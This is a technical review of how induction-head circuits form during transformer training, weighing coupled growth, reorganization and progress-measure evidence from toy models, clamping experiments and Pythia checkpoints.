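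Treating the parts as equal is also doubtful. According to *Focus and Dilution* (2026), when a simplified attention model starts with weights near zero, the query and key weights at first stay about as small as they began while the other weights grow. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) describes a similar pattern early in training. If induction heads behave this way, their parts develop partly in sequence and partly through mutual dependence.

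Some of the weights in Singh and colleagues' transformer have already grown by the time it reaches the log 2 plateau, so that plateau does not occur at zero weights either. The network could still be near a later saddle point, as in most of Zhang and colleagues' plateaus, which come after some heads have finished learning. Fewer parts may still be weak at such a point, and the second table shows how much this would shorten the wait.

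The optimiser also affects the timing. Singh and colleagues trained their transformer with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a tiny gradient doesn't always produce a tiny step. In the extreme case, all three numbers would move at a constant speed and go from 0.1 to 0.3 in a quarter of the total time instead of 70%. The loss would still be flat at first because it depends on their product, but the parts would no longer slow each other down. Gradients in real training are noisy, so Adam probably falls short of this extreme, but the times in the tables are still a poor guide to transformers.

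The toy model may understate the coupling, because each of its vectors has a fixed target apart from sign and scale. In a transformer, a previous-token head can write a token's content into the residual stream in many directions, and the induction head has to read from the direction the first head uses. The right solution for one head therefore depends on what the other has already learned.

### What the view predicts

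If all the parts start weak and depend on each other, supplying one of them should make training much faster without removing the transition. In the three-number model, holding *c* at 1 from the start reduces the time from 9.5 units to 3.0. The loss curve is still S-shaped, falling fastest when *x* reaches about 0.58. Holding *b* at 1 as well saves only another 0.8 units but removes the plateau. Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern when they clamped one of their three vectors, which sped up learning but left a transition. Clamping two gave a smooth exponential curve.

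If the parts grew independently, an experimenter would save much time only by supplying the slowest one, whereas in the symmetric version of coupled growth, it doesn't matter which part they supply.

A smooth curve after clamping could mean that only one part was left to learn, or that several remained and were already strong enough to grow quickly. Two coupled numbers that both start above 0.58 also give a curve that is steepest at the beginning. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues increased the size of the starting weights, the plateaus got shorter, and at the largest size they disappeared.

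Blocking one part from forming would distinguish the views more clearly. In the three-number model, holding *c* at zero keeps *a* and *b* from changing at all. If the parts were independent, the others would keep forming even though the loss never dropped. In Reddy's chain, blocking copying would stop everything, but copying could still begin if the previous-token head were blocked.

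## The view that the network replaces an earlier solution

A network on a plateau has usually learned to do part of its task. The transformer that Singh and colleagues trained gets half its answers right at a loss of log 2, and Reddy's network guesses among the labels in the context. According to the reorganization view, the jump happens when the network replaces or restructures this partial solution.

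The view that the network replaces an earlier solution covers three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an earlier solution is present during the plateau. A stronger claim is that training later dismantles this solution, so that the heads and weights that implemented it no longer do so. The strongest is that its removal causes the jump, which implies that the induction circuit would have appeared sooner without the earlier solution.

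### Restructuring in research on insight

The idea of restructuring goes back to the Gestalt psychologists. In their tradition, a person has an insight when they restructure their picture of a problem and so find a new way to solve it. Insight typically follows an impasse, during which the person seems blind to the solution, so many psychologists think it needs a different process from ordinary gradual learning.

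Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2023), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, tested whether gradual learning could produce the same behaviour. They showed 99 people clouds of coloured, moving dots and asked them to press one of two keys. At first, only the direction of motion predicted the right key. Later, without telling them, the researchers made colour predict it too, which helped most when the motion was hard to see. In 49 people, accuracy on the hardest trials rose more steeply than for anyone in a control group, for whom colour never became useful.

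Löwe and colleagues then trained 99 very small networks on the same task. Each one computes

answer = sign(*g*ₘ*w*ₘ*x*ₘ + *g*_c*w*_c*x*_c + noise),

where *x*ₘ and *x*_c are the motion and colour inputs. Each input has a weight *w* and a gate *g*, and training adjusts both. A penalty on the size of the gates pushes the gate of a useless input towards zero, and every update includes some random noise. Of these networks, 46 switched abruptly to using colour, after an average of 175 trials compared with 130 in people.

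The switch is abrupt because colour affects the answer only through the product of a gate and a weight. While the gate is near zero, a network can learn something about colour without using it, which Löwe and colleagues call "silent knowledge". In the first five trials after colour became useful, the networks that later switched had larger gradients on the colour gate than those that did not.

Löwe and colleagues stress that their model has no mechanism for restructuring, although the jump looks like restructuring from the outside. In the networks that switched, the old strategy weakened mostly after the switch. Their average motion gate was about 0.5 when colour became useful, still about 0.5 around the switch, and 0.2 at the end of training. This partial removal of the old solution came too late to explain the jump.

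### A simpler solution that may get in the way

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that an earlier solution delays an induction head. The researchers used only two or three different tokens and generated each training sequence from its own random Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of every possible next token for each current token. The best strategy is to find all earlier occurrences of the current token and count what followed them, which requires an induction head that averages over its matches. A cruder strategy is to count how often each token occurs in the sequence and ignore the order.

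The two-layer transformers began with uniform guesses and soon learned the cruder strategy, called the unigram solution. They stayed near it for a long time before the loss dropped again and their predictions moved from the unigram solution towards the induction solution. One-layer transformers never made this second transition.

To see why counting might come first, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two trainable parts. A list of numbers, *v*, sets how much the first layer draws on the current token, the one before it, and so on. A table, *W*, sets which pairs of tokens the second layer treats as matches.

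| Solution | *v* | *W* |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 1 for the current token, 0 elsewhere | All pairs count equally |
| Induction | 1 for the preceding token, 0 elsewhere | Only identical tokens match |

The entries of *v* all start equal, as do the entries of *W*. With two possible tokens, the first step of gradient descent correctly raises the entries of *W* for identical tokens about four times as much as the others, but it raises the wrong entry of *v* the most, the one for the current token. The entry for the preceding token becomes the largest only after the second step, once *W* has begun to favor matches.

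This gives a specific mechanism for reorganization. While the second layer is undeveloped, the gradient trains the first layer to do something it must later undo. But this is also a case of coupled growth, because the first layer gets a useful signal only as the second approaches its correct weights. Edelman and colleagues attribute the transition to this alignment between the layers. Their simplified model spends little or no time at the unigram solution, so it explains the long plateau in transformers only by analogy.

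Edelman and colleagues tested whether counting tokens delays the later solution by training transformers on chains where counting predicts no better than a uniform guess. These transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when evaluated on the original kind of chain.

Reddy's comparable experiment had the opposite result. When guessing among the context's labels no longer helped, only two of six runs reached the induction solution. The results may differ because guessing among labels trains copying, which the induction circuit also needs, whereas the unigram solution pulls the first layer towards the wrong token. An early solution might then help or hinder depending on which weights it uses. But both experiments changed the data, which changed the gradients for every part of the circuit, so the faster learning in Edelman and colleagues' test may have causes other than the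 absence of the old solution.

### Heads that change their job

To show that training dismantles an earlier solution, researchers need to follow the components that carried it out. Singh and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values intact. The cut raised the loss earlier in training but lowered the finished network's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

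That result is consistent with a replacement but doesn't establish one. The heads' direct contribution could have faded before, during or after the drop in loss. It also may not have faded at all, because the same contribution can have a smaller effect on the loss later in training. Suppose there are five possible labels, and the heads always add one unit to the score of each of the two labels in the context. On the plateau, if those two labels lead the other three by four units, removing the heads' contribution raises the loss by about 0.045. At the end, if the correct label leads all the others by ten units, removing the same contribution raises the loss by only about 0.0002.

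Attention patterns provide clearer evidence in Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*. Their network had to work out which of three tasks it was facing, where each task pairs the same 64 classes of item with labels in a different way. The context gave four item–label pairs from one task, followed by a target item that was not among them, so copying could not give the answer. The network had two layers with one attention head each, and it went through three phases:

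| Accuracy | First-layer head | Second-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Target attends to itself | Target attends to itself |
| About 75% | Target attends to the labels | Target attends to itself |
| 100% | Each label attends to its item | Target attends to the labels |

In the first phase, the network uses memorised pairs and ignores the context, so it is correct about a third of the time. In the last phase, the first-layer head acts as a previous-token head, after serving two other functions earlier. Its attention changes when accuracy jumps.

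The middle phase works because the labels in the context help identify the answer even without their items. Minegishi and colleagues derived its accuracy for a simpler version with two tasks, *K* items and *K* labels, in which every item has its own label and no item keeps the same label in both tasks. The network has memorized the two labels that the target could have. Since the target is not in the context, its correct label can't be there either, so a candidate label that appears there must be the wrong one. One of the two candidates appears with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and otherwise the network guesses and is right half the time. The accuracy is then 1/2 + 2/(*K* − 1), or 79% with 8 items and 56% with 32. Networks restricted to this circuit matched the prediction almost exactly.

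So heads do sometimes switch from one function to another. It is less clear how much this explains, because in a network with one head per layer, a new circuit has to form in a head that is already in use. When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, one head kept the old solution of relying on the target alone while the other took on the final pattern, and accuracy rose more smoothly. The second head still passed through something like the middle phase, at around step 30,000, but without a visible jump in accuracy.

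The network also doesn't need to form the earlier circuits first. When items within a class varied a lot, which makes the pairs hard to memorise, the network skipped both early phases. When there was only one task and the context always included the target's class, the setting reduced to Reddy's copying task, and accuracy rose in a single phase. The clearest succession of circuits therefore comes from a task that an ordinary induction head can't solve.

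### A fall in complexity

Attention patterns reveal only the changes that researchers know to look for. A more general measure, the local learning coefficient, estimates a network's complexity from the shape of the loss around its current weights. If many small changes to the weights leave the loss the same, few weights need precise values, and the coefficient is low.

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how the volume of low-loss weight settings around a local minimum shrinks as the loss limit tightens. If *V*(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum, then *V*(ε) becomes proportional to ε^λ as ε shrinks, apart from a logarithmic factor. For a single weight *w* with loss *w*², the loss is at most ε when *w* is between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. With loss *w*⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, λ is 1/4. A weight that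 doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

Researchers can't calculate this volume for a transformer, so they estimate λ by letting the weights wander randomly around their current values, with a pull towards low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn that the method assumes the network is at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The true values for transformers are also unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them. Wang and colleagues have more confidence in which of two estimates is larger than in their exact values.

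The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which gives a reason to expect sudden replacements. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weight settings. After *n* examples, the learner favors the region of settings with the smallest value of roughly

*n* × loss + λ log *n*.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.7 and λ = 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.6 and λ = 50. A Bayesian learner prefers the simple solution until *n* reaches about 3,200, then quickly shifts to the complex one. Both solutions were available all along, and the jump comes only from the change in preference. But gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and the general connection between the two is still poorly understood.

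In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about three million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where its estimated value briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that coincided with each stage.

| Training steps | What changed |
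|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow each token |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, and estimated complexity fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from its context |

The fifth and final stage showed no significant change. The induction circuit forms over two stages, and the fall in complexity during the first is relevant to reorganization. If training only added parts to the network, complexity should rise. The fall suggests that something became simpler or disappeared while the previous-token heads were forming.

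Hoogland and colleagues do not know what that was. They suggest that interaction between heads may be involved, and note that existing theories of training in stages describe only increases in complexity. Wang and colleagues suggest that new coordination between heads may displace what the model had learned about simpler sequences. They also found that heads which memorise many common sequences end training with higher coefficients than induction heads. Replacing memorised sequences with a general copying rule could therefore make the model simpler, but this doesn't show that such a replacement happened during the stage in question.

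One reply, from an online discussion of these results, is that the stages just reflect when new components become available. A model can't learn longer sequences until it can use position, and it can't do induction without a previous-token head, so each ability improves along an S-shaped curve once the components it needs are available. This is Jermyn and Shlegeris's explanation of plateaus applied to a language model, and it accounts for the order of the stages with much less theory. It also fits well with Hoogland and colleagues' finding that the heads that later make up the induction circuit begin to share part of the residual stream during the second stage, before complexity falls.

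The reply explains the fall less convincingly, because gaining a new component is no obvious reason for the network to become simpler. Still, an unexplained fall in an estimate is weak evidence for replacement until someone identifies what the network lost.

### Strategies that compete and share parts

Training can dismantle an induction circuit. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences like A 0 B 1 A, except that each of 12,800 classes of characters had a permanent label. The network could therefore copy the label from the context or use the one it had memorized in training. To find out which it was doing, they swapped the two labels in the context. A network that copies would then give the swapped label instead of the memorized one.

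The network first learned to copy and later switched to a hybrid strategy, in which it remembers the label but can output it only if that label appears somewhere in the context. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted toward the hybrid.

Most of the change happened in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. The second-layer induction heads stayed almost the same and became part of the new strategy. When the researchers put the final second layer and output weights into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved much as they had before the swap, except at the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer at a checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

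The strategies also helped each other. On data that only copying could solve, the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when the researchers supplied the second layer and output weights from the end of the earlier run, even though those weights then served the hybrid strategy. That run had also gone through a copying phase, and its weights might have kept some trace of it, so the researchers repeated the test with weights from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy. Copying still emerged with weights taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into training, but not with earlier or later ones.

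Their mathematical model extends the three-vector model from their 2024 work by adding a fourth vector, *d*. With *abc* standing for the table of all products of one entry from each vector, and primes again marking the correct values, the loss is

loss = (‖*a*′*b*′*c*′ − *abc*‖² + μ) × ‖*d*′*b*′*c*′ − *dbc*‖² + α‖*ad*‖²

Copying and the hybrid strategy both use the vectors *b* and *c*, which represent the second layer. Copying also uses *a*, while the hybrid strategy uses *d*. The positive constant μ makes the hybrid strategy better in the long run, and the last term penalises having both *a* and *d*. In the simulation, *d* has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, so *d* is slower to learn. Copying forms first, but *a* returns to zero as *d* grows.

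Replacing an earlier solution is hard to separate from building the induction circuit, because a second layer that develops for one strategy becomes half of another. During a plateau, the network may be using the earlier solution and building the circuit at the same time. The earlier solution can also block the circuit. When Singh and colleagues let the hybrid strategy form fully and then switched to data that allowed both strategies, copying never appeared.

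However, the observed replacement occurred later, when copying disappeared, whereas the reorganization view requires one at the original jump, when copying first formed. The replacement was also slow, which shows that a network can replace one strategy with another without a sudden change.

### Does removing the old solution cause the jump?

The evidence establishes that earlier solutions exist during many plateaus and that training removes some of them, most clearly in networks with few attention heads. There is much weaker evidence that removing them causes the jump.

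A head's attention weights always add up to one, so a head that attends more to the preceding token has to attend less to everything else. In Minegishi and colleagues' network, the old pattern would therefore fade as the new one formed, even if the old pattern had never delayed the new one. Partly for this reason, finding that both changes happen at the same time can't show which one caused the other.

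It is also unclear what the network would need to remove in the basic induction task. On the log 2 plateau, the network already carries both labels to the output, and the finished circuit still does this but adds a way to choose between them. Muşat and colleagues found that three growing numbers are enough for the whole circuit, which leaves little for training to remove. Something else could still be an obstacle, such as representation collapse, in which the network's internal vectors become nearly identical.

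If the causal claim is right, preventing the old solution from forming, or deleting it in the middle of the plateau, should make the jump happen earlier without supplying any part of the induction circuit. The other views don't predict this. Edelman and colleagues' altered Markov chains come closest to testing it. A cleaner test would keep the original data and suppress the unigram solution inside the network, for example by penalising first-layer attention to the current token. The penalty would have to leave the rest of the circuit unaffected, which is difficult when the old and new solutions share the same weights.

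## What measurements during the plateau show

Progress measures can show how far each part of the circuit has developed while the loss is flat. Plain conjunctive completion predicts that some parts are nearly finished during the plateau, while coupled growth predicts that all of them have barely begun to develop. The results so far depend a lot on the task and the measure used.

### Induction strength

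For sequences like A 0 B 1 A, Singh and colleagues define a head's induction strength as

attention to the correct label − attention to the wrong label,

where both weights are those of the final token. A head that attends equally to the two labels has a strength of 0, and one that puts 70% on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one has a strength of 0.4.

In Singh and colleagues' network, the strengths of the eight second-layer heads rose as the loss left the log 2 plateau. Head 3 rose first and ended up the strongest, but all eight came to behave somewhat like induction heads. Stronger heads also did better by themselves. When the researchers switched off all but one second-layer head in the trained network, accuracy was 98% with Head 3 and 75% with Head 2.

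This measure doesn't rule out that an induction head was forming during the plateau, because it could hardly have detected one. Suppose a head goes from putting 10% of its attention on each of two labels to putting 50% on each. It has learned to ignore everything except the labels, but its strength stays at 0. Reddy's measure of total attention to the labels, which rose before the transition, detects this kind of change.

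The loss and the induction strength are also linked once copying works. Suppose the network multiplies a difference in attention by ten to produce a lead at the output. A strength of only 0.05 then gives the correct label a lead of 0.5, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47. Copying already works on the log 2 plateau, so the strength has to stay close to zero as long as the loss is flat. A head can find the correct label only when the previous-token head and matching both work, so a strength of zero doesn't show which of them is missing.

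### A task where attention improves first

The clearest example of gradual improvement during a flat loss comes from a different task. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to compute moving sums. Each sequence has 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, a separator, and then 16 outputs. The first output copies the first input. Every later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input at the same position and the input before it. For example, inputs that begin 5, 9, 14 give outputs that begin 5, 14, 6.

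The model has one layer, with a single attention head followed by a small feed-forward network. It uses linear attention, where the weight from position *i* to position *j* is

*A*ᵢⱼ = (*W*_K *h*ⱼ) · (*W*_Q *h*ᵢ)

head's output at *i* = *W*_O Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *W*_V *h*ⱼ

Here *h*ⱼ is the vector at position *j*, and the sum covers all positions up to *i*. The weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one.

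In the trained model, each output attends to just the one or two inputs it needs. Gopalani and Hu call this set of useful pairs Ω and define an attention progress measure (APM) as the share of all attention that falls on it:

APM = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ ᵢₙ Ω |*A*ᵢⱼ| / Σ |*A*ᵢⱼ|

During training, the APM rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8. Equal attention to every visible token would give an APM of about 0.08 at the output positions. The model made hidden progress in the strict sense between about steps 50 and 150, when the APM climbed noticeably while the loss barely fell. The loss dropped only after that.

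However, the task doesn't require an induction circuit. The seventh output always depends on the sixth and seventh inputs, whatever their values, so the head can find them by position, without comparing tokens or using an earlier head's output. The result shows that attention can improve during a plateau, but not that a previous-token head or token matching does.

Some of their other tasks are closer to induction. In one, a two-layer model had to rearrange a sequence into an order given in the context. On its plateau, it produced the right tokens in the wrong order, which resembles the log 2 plateau.

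### Repeated outputs and parallel vectors

While the loss was flat, the moving-sum model had already learned part of the task. It got the first output right, because that only requires copying. For the rest, it tended to repeat the same token. The share of outputs identical to the next one rose from a small value to about 0.8 in the first 50 training steps.

The network's internal vectors also became similar across output positions. Gopalani and Hu measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity, excluding the first output, rose quickly to about 0.95. They call this representation collapse. It makes the repetition unsurprising, because a network with nearly the same vector at every position will tend to predict the same token at each one.

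The collapse arises at the attention layer. The vectors at different positions are distinct just before that layer, but almost parallel and much longer just after it. The head probably adds roughly the same large vector at every position because it has not yet learned to attend to different inputs for different outputs. Both repetition and similarity began to fall between steps 50 and 150, as the APM rose.

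The problem also occurs outside toy models. Gopalani and Hu examined Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, using 100 simple science questions. In four models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity in the last layer started between 0.4 and 0.65 and passed 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. However, these measurements describe the network's general state and don't link the collapse to induction heads.

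Representation collapse could be the kind of obstacle proposed in the reorganization view, since it sets in early and disappears as the model improves. But it could equally be a symptom of attention that the model hasn't yet learned. Telling these apart would require an intervention that reduces the collapse without changing attention, and all the interventions so far work through attention.

### Does the measured progress set the timing?

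Gopalani and Hu tested whether better attention shortens the plateau by multiplying the attention weights at the useful positions by a constant during training, for every output except the first. Multiplying by 10 from the start made the model learn faster, and similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Doing this from step 25, 50 or 75 also sped up learning and made similarity drop at once. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened both the plateau and the collapse.

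These are large changes. If a head has 10% of its attention on the useful positions, multiplying by 10 raises their share to 53%, and multiplying by 0.2 lowers it to about 2%. Linear attention weights don't have to sum to one, so the factor of 10 also multiplies the useful tokens' contribution by ten, along with the gradient that reaches the queries and keys through it. Some of the faster learning may therefore come from stronger gradients rather than a better attention pattern.

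A separate set of experiments avoids this problem. Gopalani and Hu fixed some of the weights at their values from a finished run and retrained the rest from random values.

| Weights taken from the finished run | Result |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, queries and keys | No significant plateau; similarity peaked at about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and all attention weights | Slightly faster still; similarity peaked at about 0.15 |
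| Feed-forward network | Plateau and collapse remained |
| Embeddings and output layer | Plateau and collapse remained |

Supplying the embeddings (the vectors that encode each token and its position) together with the output layer didn't help, so the improvement in the top row must depend on the queries and keys. The slow part of this task is therefore learning where to attend. The feed-forward network, which has to do the modular arithmetic, learns quickly once attention is right.

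The comparison is slightly biased against the feed-forward network. When attention is fixed, the later layers can learn to use whatever it outputs. But a fixed feed-forward network works only with inputs arranged as they were in its original run, and a new attention layer has to learn to produce that arrangement. Supplying a trained feed-forward network may therefore save less time than expected from how hard the network is to learn.

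These results seem to fit conjunctive completion, because one part is slow to learn, its progress is visible before the plateau ends, and supplying it removes the plateau. But the slow part may itself be a small group of coupled parts, like the queries, keys and values in Zhang and colleagues' linear attention. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn.

### Flat scores in a task that needs both heads

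The results are different in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, a task that does require an induction circuit. In the default run, each context consists of eight random vectors of 16 numbers. A final vector has a correlation of about 0.69 with one of them, and the model has to predict a fixed transformation of the vector that came after the match. The matching vector can be anywhere except at the end, so the model can't use position to find it. All the vectors are random, so there are no pairs to memorise.

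The two-layer model has nine heads in each layer and uses ordinary softmax attention. If *a*(*t*, *s*) is the attention from position *t* to position *s*, *T* is the number of context vectors and *m* is the position of the match, the two main scores are

previous-token score = (1/*T*) Σₜ *a*(*t*, *t* − 1)

induction score = *a*(final, *m* + 1)

The sum runs from the second position to the final one. Both scores have a maximum of 1, but an untrained head doesn't score 0. With eight context vectors, spreading attention evenly gives a previous-token score of about 0.34 and an induction score of about 0.13. The previous-token score is higher because the early positions have few others to attend to. On this task, a score near these values is negligible.

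Both kinds of head were missing at step 120 and present by step 200. The highest score of any head in the network stayed near its untrained level throughout the plateau, then rose close to 1 as the loss dropped.

This is hard to reconcile with the plain version of conjunctive completion. Reddy's first-layer head, which also formed only at the transition, is further evidence against it. Both results are consistent with coupled growth. They are also consistent with a chain that starts with copying, because neither score measures copying, so copying could have improved during the plateau without changing either score.

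The transition probably looks more sudden than it otherwise would because the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was still rising when it happened. The rate increased linearly over the first 200 steps, and the last 80 of those steps account for 64% of the summed learning rate. This can't be the whole explanation, since lower learning rates delayed the drop without changing its character. Harder versions of the task, with a weaker correlation or more context vectors relative to the vectors' size, had later and more gradual transitions.

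The one-layer models in the same study never solved the task, but their scores still rose somewhat. Models can therefore move some way towards these attention patterns without a second layer to complete the circuit. This complicates the case for coupled growth, because we would not expect it if the parts were strictly interdependent.

### Linear attention and softmax attention

Part of the contrast between the two studies may come from the type of attention rather than the task. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer networks to output the preceding token at every position, which isolates the function of a previous-token head. They compared networks trained on different amounts of data.

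With softmax attention, the network switched abruptly at around 300 training sequences from attending to everything equally to attending to the preceding token. With linear attention, it first learned to attend to everything equally and then shifted smoothly towards the preceding token as the data increased. Lavie and colleagues explain the jump with a theory of which attention pattern the data favor. For softmax attention, two separate patterns are each better than any similar pattern, and the jump occurs when the favored one changes.

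A jump between networks trained on different amounts of data doesn't imply a jump over time within one training run. But the experiment shows that the same simple job can look sudden or gradual depending on the softmax, so the smooth rise of the APM may be partly due to linear attention.

*Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) had argued that softmax can cause plateaus by making gradients very small. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, which has no softmax, to rule this out as the only cause. When they repeated the task with softmax attention, the outputs still became repetitive and the vectors still collapsed, but the plateau was longer.

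### How a measure can hide or create gradual change

The softmax also affects what researchers see when they plot attention. Suppose one token's score leads all the others by a certain amount, and the others are tied. Its attention then depends on how many competitors it has:

| Lead in score | Attention with 16 other tokens | Attention with 1,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.7% |
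| 4 | 77% | 5% |
| 6 | 96% | 29% |
| 8 | 99% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 96% |

If the lead grew at a constant speed, a plot of the scores would be a straight line, but a plot of the same head's attention in the long context would stay at or below 5% for the first 40% of the time and then climb steeply. A flat attention curve, especially in a long context, is therefore weak evidence that the head is not changing.

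Plotting scores can instead overstate progress. With 1,000 competitors, a lead of 2 still leaves more than 99% of the attention elsewhere, so the head passes on almost nothing useful. Such a lead counts as progress only if it shortens the remaining wait, which the plot doesn't show. The size of a score is also meaningless by itself, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves attention unchanged.

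Looking at the weights behind the scores doesn't guarantee an earlier signal either. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, writes the score before the softmax as

score(*i*, *j*) = *x*ᵢᵀ*Mx*ⱼ,

where *M* combines the query and key matrices and *x*ᵢ is the vector that the head reads at position *i*. In Pythia models, Li followed how strongly each head's *M* acts like a rotation, which is typical of their previous-token heads. This signature appeared together with the behaviour and not before it. But random matrices are strongly rotational too. The previous-token heads end up close to that random level while most other heads fall below it, so the measure leaves little room for an early rise.

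Measured progress also depends on how researchers combine scores from different heads. If one head out of eight improves from 0.1 to 0.9 while the rest stay at 0.1, the average rises only to 0.2, which is easy to overlook. If all eight heads jump at different times, the average climbs in small steps and looks gradual. Averaging over training runs with different transition times has the same effect. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* plots the highest score among all heads, which makes sense when a single good head is enough, but the curve may not show when a different head becomes the highest scorer. Singh and colleagues plot each head separately, so the early lead of Head 3 is visible.

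The scale of a graph can also make steady exponential growth look like a plateau. A quantity that starts at 0.001 and grows tenfold every 50 steps takes 100 steps to reach 0.1 and only 50 more to reach 1. On a linear axis, it looks flat and then rises sharply, while on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line. In coupled growth, the parts start small, so their early growth is easy to miss on a linear axis.

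Finally, no measure can show what happens between two checkpoints. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a 14-million-weight Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000, because the public checkpoints were too far apart around the time induction heads form. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) used ten checkpoints for each of three larger models. In Pythia 1B, induction heads and attention sinks (heads that attend mainly to the start of the text) seemed to emerge together at 6 billion training tokens, but the paper acknowledges that closer checkpoints might show that one forms first.

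Claims that two parts form at the same moment are especially unreliable when checkpoints are sparse. Some public models have no checkpoints from the plateau at all. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that the earliest checkpoint of the original OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, when the transition is probably already over.

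## What happens when parts of the circuit are supplied from the start of training

Saved checkpoints can't show what would have happened if one part of the circuit had been ready earlier. To find out, Singh and colleagues used clamping. At every training step, they replaced chosen activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) with ideal values and let everything else learn as usual. They borrowed the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch chosen neurons on or off in a living brain.

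### Overwriting activations while the rest learns

In a clamped training step, the network processes a batch of sequences normally until it reaches a chosen activation, such as one head's attention pattern. The program replaces that activation with its ideal value, and the later computations use the replacement. When the program computes the gradients, none pass back through the replaced values. If the attention pattern is replaced, that head's query and key matrices stop changing, while its value and output matrices learn as if attention had always been perfect.

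The network is the small one described earlier, with two attention-only layers of eight heads each. Its training data use 50 characters, with one image of each, and five labels. The characters form 1,225 pairs. The labels form ten, of which Singh and colleagues use eight for training and hold out two for testing. Each combination of a character pair and a training label pair can appear in eight ways, depending on the order of the characters, which label goes with which, and which character comes last, so there are 78,400 different training sequences. The main clamping results held for all five random initializations.

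### Why borrowed weights make a poor clamp

Singh and colleagues trained three networks on the task from different random starting weights, then copied and froze the first layer of each. They trained a new second layer on top of each copy, always starting it from the initial second-layer weights of the same one of the three networks. This second layer learned much faster on the first layer from its own network than on either of the others.

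All three first layers could already do their job, so the difference must come from how well the directions they write to match the directions the second layer reads from. The two layers' random starting weights are unrelated, so the good match must have developed while they trained together.

This makes frozen weights a poor way to measure how hard the remaining parts are to learn, because the result depends on which network the weights came from. It is also evidence for coupled growth, although from only three networks. The first layer seems to learn to write where the second layer can already read.

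### Spare heads

The trained network contains several induction heads that can substitute for one another. Switching off Head 3 lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, and switching off any other second-layer head has almost no effect. Removing heads one at a time can therefore make them all look unimportant, even though Head 3 alone solves nearly all the sequences and the other seven together can do about as well.

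The spare heads are also useful during training. When Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active from the start, the network learned the task whichever head they chose, but the transition came later than with all eight. With Head 3 and any one other head active, the loss curve was almost the same as with all eight.

The heads also seem to affect each other's development. Head 1 is the third slowest to learn when trained alone, yet it is the second to emerge in the full network. Perhaps the later heads learn to correct the earlier ones' mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Of the 1,553 sequences that Head 3 alone gets wrong, Head 5 alone gets 56% right, compared with 65% of all sequences, so these sequences seem to be harder for every head. But when the researchers gave each trained head perfect attention, Head 3 made relatively more errors copying two of the five labels,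 and Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two.

Language models have similar groups of heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* finds that in a model with 14 million weights, changing the training data strengthens or weakens some induction heads much more than others, though all of them keep copying.

Since one second-layer head is enough to produce a transition, Singh and colleagues focused their clamping experiments on the circuit around Head 3.

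### Five clamps

| Supplied from the start | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Writing that token forward, matching, copying | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Sharper transition, about 75,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth, with no plateau |
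| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

These durations cover the transition but not the wait before it. The paper gives them in iterations, but they are probably counts of training sequences. A standard run covers a million sequences in batches of 32, which is only about 31,000 updates.

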